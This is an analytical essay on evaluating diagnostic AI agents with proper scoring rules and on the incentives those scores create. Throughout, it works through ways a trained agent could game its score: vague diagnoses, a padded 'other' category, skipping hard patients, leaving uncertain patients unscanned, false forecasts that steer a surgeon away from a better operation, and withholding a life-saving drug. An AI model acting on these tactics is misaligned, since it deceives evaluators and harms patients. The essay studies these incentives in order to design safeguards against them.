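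The three-answer model had more trouble with hard questions with a single right answer. On a version of HotpotQA with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, its three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so its three confidences should usually have added up to much less than one. Puri and colleagues found that they strongly tended to add up to one. The format rules allowed a lower total, but training didn't correct the problem. The model's first answer had a calibration error of 0.31, against 0.13 for the one-answer RLCR model. Adding an explicit line for "none of these" might help, because the model could assign the leftover probability to it, but the experiment didn't include one.

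Evaluators can remove the nonsense problem by fixing the list of conditions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) train a model this way for general decisions. The user supplies the options, the model gives a probability for each, and the training loss adds the log score to the Brier score. Such a model can't swap a hard diagnosis for an absurd one, so it needs no extra reward for being right. But it also can't name a disease that isn't on the list.

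### Vague diagnoses and a large "other"

RLCR removes the incentive to give absurd answers, but it rewards vague ones. For the patient with a 0.80 probability of "infection", 0.55 of "pneumonia" and 0.15 of "pneumococcal pneumonia", the expected rewards for those answers are 0.64, 0.30 and 0.02 if the grader accepts all three wordings. An agent trained on this reward would learn to write "infection", or even "some illness", which would earn a higher reward.

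A developer could multiply the reward for specific diagnoses, but the agent would still do better answering "infection" unless pneumococcal pneumonia earned more than 28 times as much. With a multiplier that large, the agent would start naming bacteria on weak evidence. A strict grader that rejects broader terms is better, though it will also reject some correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Puri and colleagues required an exact text match, so the right disease under another name counted as wrong. The safest remedy is again a fixed list of equally specific conditions, but someone has to write the definitions and keep them up to date.

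An "other" category is safe when the list of conditions is fixed, because the agent can't change what belongs in it. If the agent chooses which conditions to name, it can lower its expected loss by grouping the diagnoses it is unsure about under "other". In the chest-pain case, the honest five-way forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.692. An agent that names only embolism, at 0.10, and puts 0.90 on "other" has an expected loss of 0.18. If it instead names only an impossible disease, at 0, and puts 1.00 on "other", its loss is 0.

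Requiring the agent to name every condition it considers more than 5% likely only partly solves this, because evaluators can't check which conditions those are. They can instead divide the "other" probability among the unnamed diseases according to how common they are, and apply the log score to the result. Suppose musculoskeletal pain accounts for 40% of the chest pain that isn't due to embolism. If that is the confirmed diagnosis, an agent that put 0.90 on "other" is treated as having given it 0.36, for a loss of 1.02. If the agent had named it at 0.45, the loss would have been 0.80. Under this method, naming a disease improves the agent's expected score whenever its estimate is more accurate than the base rates.

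This requires a base rate for every disease on a very long list, and some of those rates will be little better than guesses. It also produces very large losses for rare diseases. If a disease makes up one in 10,000 of the "other" cases, an agent that put 0.90 on "other" would have a loss of 9.3 when a patient turned out to have it.

### Easy patients

An agent that can decline to forecast can improve its average score by skipping difficult patients, the ones for whom a doctor most needs a forecast. In the example of 1,000 breathless patients, skipping the 200 with a 30% forecast would cut the agent's average Brier loss from 0.080 to 0.0475.

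The remedy is to score every eligible patient and fill in the base rate whenever the agent gives no forecast. Forecasting 10% for those 200 patients would give an average loss of 0.25, so skipping them would raise the overall loss to 0.088. Tan and colleagues use a harsher rule in training. If a model doesn't give a usable confidence, the software assigns the worst possible one for that answer. This discourages evasion, but in a hospital it would also penalize an agent for a network failure. The hospital must also keep its own list of eligible patients, because an agent's records won't show the ones it never opened.

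Evaluators can also remove the incentive to avoid hard patients by adding up how much the agent improves on the base-rate forecast instead of averaging its losses. The 200 high-risk patients then contribute 0.04 each, or 8 points in total, and the 800 others contribute 0.0025 each, or 2 points.

The score's weak point is the base rate. If evaluators use a base rate of 10% at a general practice where only 1% of patients have an embolism, an agent that predicts 1% for every patient gains 0.0081 per patient without reading any charts. A developer could seek out clinics where the evaluators' base rate is wrong. Each clinic therefore needs its own base rate, estimated from earlier patients, but a small clinic may have had too few embolisms to estimate one.

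Developers can choose cases too. A company can try its agent at ten hospitals and publish only the best three results without breaking any scoring rule. Registering every trial before it starts prevents this, but it adds some paperwork and makes failures public.

### Late and revised forecasts

Locking the forecast at an event such as the first ECG stops an agent from waiting for the answer. Revisions give the agent another way to game the score, since it may file many forecasts for the same patient.

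An agent scored on its average loss can lower that average by repeating a late forecast. Suppose a patient has an embolism. The agent first gives it a probability of 0.10, for a yes/no Brier loss of 0.81, and after the scan raises the probability to 0.99, for a loss of 0.0001. The average loss is 0.405, but if the agent files the second forecast nine times, the average falls to 0.081. Scoring only the last forecast is no better, because the early ones, which could have guided the choice of tests, then don't count.

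Evaluators can choose a few checkpoints in advance, such as the first ECG, the first blood results and the end of the first day. At each one they score the latest forecast on file, or the base rate if there isn't one, and then average the scores. Extra revisions don't raise the average by themselves, and an agent that waits is scored on the base rate until it makes a forecast. The hospital has to run the agent at every checkpoint, even for patients whose charts haven't changed. It also has to decide how much each checkpoint counts, and a schedule that suits chest pain may be useless for unexplained weight loss.

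### Contests with one winner

If only the best agent gets a prize or a contract, agents can have a reason to misreport their probabilities, even with fixed questions, a complete list of patients and a firm deadline. In 2007 Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically not report their true probabilities.

Suppose eleven agents forecast embolism for 1,000 patients, and all correctly estimate each patient's risk at 30%. If all eleven report 0.30, they tie, and each has a 9% chance of winning a random draw. If one agent instead reports 0.29 for every patient, its expected loss rises by only 0.0001 per patient, but it beats the other ten whenever fewer than 295 patients have an embolism. This happens about 35% of the time, so the small misreport nearly quadruples the agent's chance of winning.

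Real agents won't have identical beliefs, and a large gap in skill would outweigh any gain from exaggeration. But several leading agents may well have nearly the same score, and then a small exaggeration could decide which comes first. A pass mark has a similar effect, because an agent just short of it has reason to gamble.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018 that replaces the direct comparison of scores with a lottery. For each patient, one of the n agents wins a point, and each agent's chance of winning it is

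(1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / n

where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The agent with the most points at the end wins the contest. An agent's chance of each point rises in direct proportion to its own proper score, so it does best by reporting honestly, provided that it regards the patients' outcomes as independent.

The lottery adds a lot of noise. Suppose two agents have average Brier losses of 0.080 and 0.090, as in the example of the 1,000 breathless patients. The better one has a 50.5% chance of winning each point, and after 1,000 patients it would win the contest only about 62% of the time. Comparing their average scores directly would pick the better agent more than 99% of the time if both reported honestly. With only a few thousand patients, a hospital would do better to pay each developer in proportion to its agent's score than to award a single prize,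 although it would then be paying for some agents it doesn't intend to use.

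## Agents that influence which diagnosis is confirmed

A clinical agent that forecasts a diagnosis may also order a scan, suggest a diagnosis to the doctor who writes the discharge summary, or recommend a drug that clears the signs of disease. Any of these actions can change the confirmed diagnosis that evaluators score the forecast against.

The proof that honest reporting minimizes expected loss assumes that the agent's report doesn't change the chance of each outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and most work on scoring rules relies on it.

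### Choosing whom to scan

In the example of 1,000 breathless patients, an agent could cut its average Brier loss from 0.080 to 0.0475 by declining to forecast for the 200 at high risk. If the agent also orders the scans, and evaluators score only its forecasts for scanned patients, it can achieve the same reduction while forecasting honestly for everyone. It does this by never scanning the high-risk patients, who most need a scan and have 60 of the 100 embolisms.

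Substituting the base rate for missing forecasts doesn't help, because the agent made forecasts for these patients and only their diagnoses are missing. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't help either, because no high-risk patient has any chance of a scan.

Evaluators could instead add up the agent's improvement on the base-rate forecast. When every diagnosis is known, this removes the incentive to skip hard patients. But if the agent chooses whom to scan, each scanned patient with risk p adds an expected (p − 0.10)² to its total, where 0.10 is the base rate. The agent therefore gains more by scanning a patient at 1% risk (0.0081) than one at 15% (0.0025), who needs the scan more.

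The agent can also lower its loss by ordering a test that often misses the disease. A chest X-ray rarely shows an embolism, so if evaluators count patients with clear X-rays as not having one, a 5% forecast will nearly always have a loss of 0.0025. The agent doesn't have to plan any of this, because training on the score can reinforce a habit of leaving uncertain patients unscanned.

### When doctors act on the forecast

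If doctors scan every patient whose forecast is above 10%, the agent decides who gets a scan even though only doctors can order one. It can prevent a scan by reporting 10% when it believes the risk is 30%. The forecast then isn't scored, because without the scan there is no confirmed diagnosis to compare it with.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 in a general setting, where someone asks an expert about several options and then picks one. Only the chosen option's outcome becomes known, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Othman and Sandholm showed that if the forecasts determine the choice without chance, no scoring rule makes honesty strictly the best strategy.

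*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The existing forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3, and the company rewards the expert for improving on the existing forecast. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

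An agent can lower its expected loss by making a false forecast that leaves the patient worse off. Suppose it correctly believes that 30% of patients with a certain back problem are still in pain a year after an operation, compared with 95% of those who wait. If the agent reports these figures, the surgeon operates and the agent's expected loss is 0.21. If it claims that 99% are still in pain after the operation, the surgeon waits, and the agent's honest 95% forecast for waiting has an expected loss of 0.0475. Because the patient doesn't have the operation, nobody discovers that the 99% was false.

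In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same incentive for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. Under a Brier score, the expert does best by recommending the action with the most predictable result, even if that result is certain to be bad. They prove that a client who always follows the recommendation can safely reward only a good recommendation and an accurate estimate of how well it will turn out on average. Such a reward is like giving the expert shares in the client's project. For a clinical agent, that would mean a reward based on how well the patient does, with no separate reward for accurate diagnostic probabilities.

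### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues show that forecasts can guide decisions and still be scored in a way that rewards honesty if every option has some chance of being chosen. The evaluator divides each score by the probability that the chosen option would be chosen (inverse-probability weighting). Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they know will never be marked, but they have a reason to work on every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

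In the back-pain example, suppose the surgeon operates on 90% of patients and a computer picks the other 10% at random to wait. The agent's loss is multiplied by 1/0.9 after an operation and by 10 after waiting. An honest agent's expected loss is 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. If it claims 99% for the operation, its expected loss rises to 0.734, because the surgeon will operate on some patients anyway. These figures stay the same however the hospital divides patients between the two options, so the agent can't gain by influencing the choice.

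This approach adds noise to the scores. The table shows how many patients the evaluators need to estimate an honest agent's average loss with a standard error of 0.02.

| Chance of waiting | Standard deviation of one patient's weighted loss | Patients needed | Patients who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 430 | 210 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1,070 | 110 |
| 1% | 2.02 | 10,200 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.38 | 102,000 | 100 |

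If each patient has a 1% chance of being assigned to wait, a single patient who waits and recovers adds about 90 to the total loss. Making waiting rarer also does little to protect patients overall, because about 100 of them must still wait before the estimate is precise enough. No surgeon should agree to that when the operation is clearly better. Random assignment is acceptable mainly when doctors don't know which option is better, as in an ordinary clinical trial.

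*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests basing the decision on a forecast of a proxy outcome instead. For embolism, a hospital could give every breathless patient a D-dimer test and score the agent's forecast of the result. The doctors could then choose whom to scan without a lottery. But many things besides a clot raise D-dimer, so an agent could forecast the test result well and still be poor at forecasting embolism.

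Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a competition in which one agent's gain is another's loss. If two agents know the same things, leaving patients with uncertain diagnoses unscanned improves both their scores equally, so neither gains an advantage. An agent that forecasts some patients' diagnoses better than its rival might still gain from having more of those patients scanned.

### Diagnoses that clinicians copy

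Incorporation bias arises when the result under evaluation helps to determine the reference diagnosis. If a clinician reads "pneumonia, 0.70" and then writes "pneumonia" in the discharge summary, scoring the forecast against that summary partly compares the forecast with itself. Diagnostic momentum, the tendency for a tentative label to become firmer as clinicians pass it on, makes this worse. For example, "possible pneumonia" in the emergency department becomes "pneumonia" on the ward.

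Suppose the agent's leading diagnosis is right for 70% of patients, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.70. Doctors who haven't seen the forecast would correct all the mistakes, but doctors who have seen it copy half of them into the record. The record then agrees with the agent for 85% of patients. The agent's average Brier loss for its leading diagnosis falls from 0.21 to 0.15, and the agent could lower it to 0.1275 by reporting 0.85. For 15% of patients, the evaluators count a wrong diagnosis as right.

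An agent trained on these records could also learn to name diagnoses that doctors rarely challenge. Musculoskeletal pain is a likely example, because no test confirms it. Under the settlement rule for chest pain, the two physicians who settle the diagnosis don't see the forecast, but they read notes by clinicians who may have seen it.

Experiments give good reason to worry that clinicians will copy an agent's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced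 ones.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from a language model. The odds ratio was 46, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

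Clinicians don't always follow a model's suggestions. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who had already written their own differential tended to stick to it after seeing the model's. The researchers think that asking clinicians for their own list first may have strengthened this tendency.

All of these studies measured answers on test cases, not the diagnoses that hospitals recorded for patients. Evidence from real records is weaker and comes from organizations that aren't neutral, since insurers pay for the diagnoses that hospitals code and hospitals earn money from them. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents American health insurers. The analysis found a significant increase in maternity patients coded as having anaemia from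 acute blood loss, without the transfusions or other treatment that this diagnosis usually requires. According to the article, AI note-writing tools may be partly responsible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated and says that they ignore other causes, such as an ageing population.

The wording of AI-written notes could be part of the cause. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) summarizes a preprint that compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed. Clinicians added words such as "possible" more often than they removed them, which suggests that the drafts tended to sound too certain. American coding rules don't allow outpatient clinics to code a probable diagnosis for this purpose, so removing one such word can turn a suspected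 disease into a recorded one. The opportunities for this are growing, since 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey cited by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out what an agent should report when its forecast affects the outcome. They treat a forecast as honest if it matches what the agent expects to happen once the forecast is public, and call this a fixed point.

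Suppose the chance that a patient's record will say "pneumonia" is 24% plus one fifth of the agent's forecast. A forecast of 30% is a fixed point, since 24% + 6% = 30%. If the agent reports q, its expected Brier loss is

(0.24 + 0.2q)(1 − q)² + (0.76 − 0.2q)q² = 0.24 − 0.28q + 0.6q²

This is lowest when q is 0.28/1.2, or 23.3%. The record will then list pneumonia 28.7% of the time, so the best-scoring forecast is about five percentage points too low. The agent gains because a lower forecast also makes the record more predictable. A stronger influence increases the distortion. If each percentage-point change in the forecast moved the probability of a pneumonia record by 0.375 points, and 30% were still the fixed point, the agent would score best by forecasting 0%, although about 19% of records would still list pneumonia.

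Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best report is almost never a fixed point. For yes/no forecasts, they find rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the evaluator likes if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules must penalize errors at some probabilities far more than at others. No such rule exists for three or more outcomes, which is a problem for scoring a whole differential. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one diagnosis to another.

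There may also be several fixed points. In their example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, because readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.24 at 60%, so the forecaster has a reason to publish 10% or 90%, which would make a run much less or much more likely than publishing 60% would. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

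The incentive disappears if training treats past outcomes as fixed. Suppose developers repeatedly fit the agent to the records its last version produced. Starting from a forecast of 10%, the successive versions forecast 26%, 29.2% and 29.8%, and approach 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. At a fixed point, the forecast matches the rate of confirmed diagnoses in the records, which may differ from the share of patients who have the disease. If 20% of these patients actually have pneumonia, the agent will still settle on 30%.

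### Treatment that hides the disease

Suppose a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of a bacterial infection in the blood. The laboratory does a blood culture, which means it tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample. The culture detects 90% of these infections if a nurse takes the sample before the first dose of antibiotics, but only 50% if she takes it afterwards. Doctors give antibiotics immediately if the agent's forecast is above 20%, and otherwise wait until the nurse has taken the blood.

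If the agent forecasts above 20%, only 15% of cultures will be positive, and if it forecasts 20% or less, 27% will be, so no forecast of the culture result can match the rate that results. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a matching forecast, or fixed point, always exists when the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, but here the outcome jumps at the treatment threshold. The agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting just over 20%, which gives a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.15 if it reports the patient's true risk.

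Taking the blood before giving antibiotics removes most of the problem when it doesn't delay treatment. If the patient is too ill to wait, the settlement rule should also accept evidence that antibiotics don't quickly erase, such as an abscess on a scan. Treatment can also make a wrong forecast look right. A patient with a virus may recover while taking antibiotics, and a doctor may then conclude that the infection was bacterial.

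### When a bad outcome improves the score

An agent that predicts a 95% chance that a patient will die has a Brier loss of 0.0025 if the patient dies and 0.9025 if the patient lives. If the agent also recommends treatment, it can get a better score by not suggesting the drug that would save the patient.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study prediction markets in which forecasters can profit by changing the outcome. A market on terrorist attacks could reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's market on a product launch could reward sabotage. They identify all the proper scoring rules that never reward an action harmful to the organizer. In the worst case, the extra cost of using such a rule grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

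For a forecast of death, the evaluator can add 1 to the agent's loss whenever the patient dies. This penalty doesn't depend on the report, so the agent still does best by reporting its true probability. Without the penalty, an agent that reports q gains at most 2q − 1 from a death. This is never more than 1, so the penalty is always enough to cancel the gain. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar idea for workers who forecast when they will finish a task and could slow down to match the forecast. Its rule rewards an accurate forecast but always gives a higher reward for finishing sooner.

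The agent can do little to prevent a clot that is already there, so applying this penalty to a confirmed embolism would mainly encourage it not to look for one. The penalty has to depend on harm to the patient, such as death or disability, which someone will notice whether or not the agent orders a scan.

Developers may also have interests besides the score, such as a fee for each scan. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for experts who care which decision the client makes. As Chen and colleagues explain, these rules compensate the expert for any loss when the client makes a decision other than the one the expert prefers.

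### Separating the forecaster from the answer

Hospitals can also limit the agent's influence directly, but most of the ways to do this block only part of it.

| Safeguard | Choice of tests | Recorded diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster can't order tests or treatment | Works only if doctors don't act on the forecast | No effect | Works only if doctors don't act on the forecast |
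| Physicians who can't see the forecast settle the diagnosis | No effect | Works if the notes don't repeat the forecast | No effect |
| The forecaster can't order anything, and nobody treating the patient sees the forecast | Works | Works | Works |

The first safeguard is to use one agent to forecast and another to order tests. The forecaster is trained with a proper score, and the other agent with a reward based on patients' health. The two agents need separate training as well as separate instructions. Decision2Care already uses different queries to get its differential and its choice of tests, but it sends them to the same model. Training that model to improve its forecasting score could also change which tests it chooses.

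To keep the agent's forecast from influencing the confirmed diagnosis, the hospital should have physicians diagnose from the original evidence, without seeing the forecast or any note that quotes it. A second radiologist can read the scan without seeing the first report. This takes a lot of specialist time, so a hospital might do it for a random sample of patients and check how often the new diagnosis differs from the discharge diagnosis.

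### Whether hiding the forecast harms patients

Hiding the forecast from everyone who treats the patient is the most reliable safeguard, but then the forecast can't help the patient. If the agent gives aortic dissection a 40% chance and the doctor is about to send the patient home, withholding the forecast to keep the score unbiased would be indefensible.

Nobody yet knows whether a new agent's forecasts help. Wrong suggestions can do harm, as the mammogram study showed, and patients in a silent trial get the same care they would have had without the agent. A short silent trial is therefore reasonable at first, but continuing it becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the forecasts are good. Even during the trial, the software can reveal any forecast that gives a dangerous disease a probability above an agreed threshold. Evaluators should report those patients separately, because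 the warning may have changed their tests and treatment.

After the silent trial, the hospital can randomly choose which doctors see the forecasts. Suppose musculoskeletal pain is the recorded diagnosis for 45% of patients whose doctors can't see the forecasts and 52% of patients whose doctors can. With about 800 patients in each group, a difference of this size would usually be statistically significant, and the forecasts would be the likely cause. The doctors could be copying the agent or making better diagnoses. To find out which, physicians who can't see the forecasts could review patients from both groups. If the doctors are copying, the hospital can ask them to write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. That would give the evaluators an independent opinion, but doctors might then be slower to change their minds when the agent is right.
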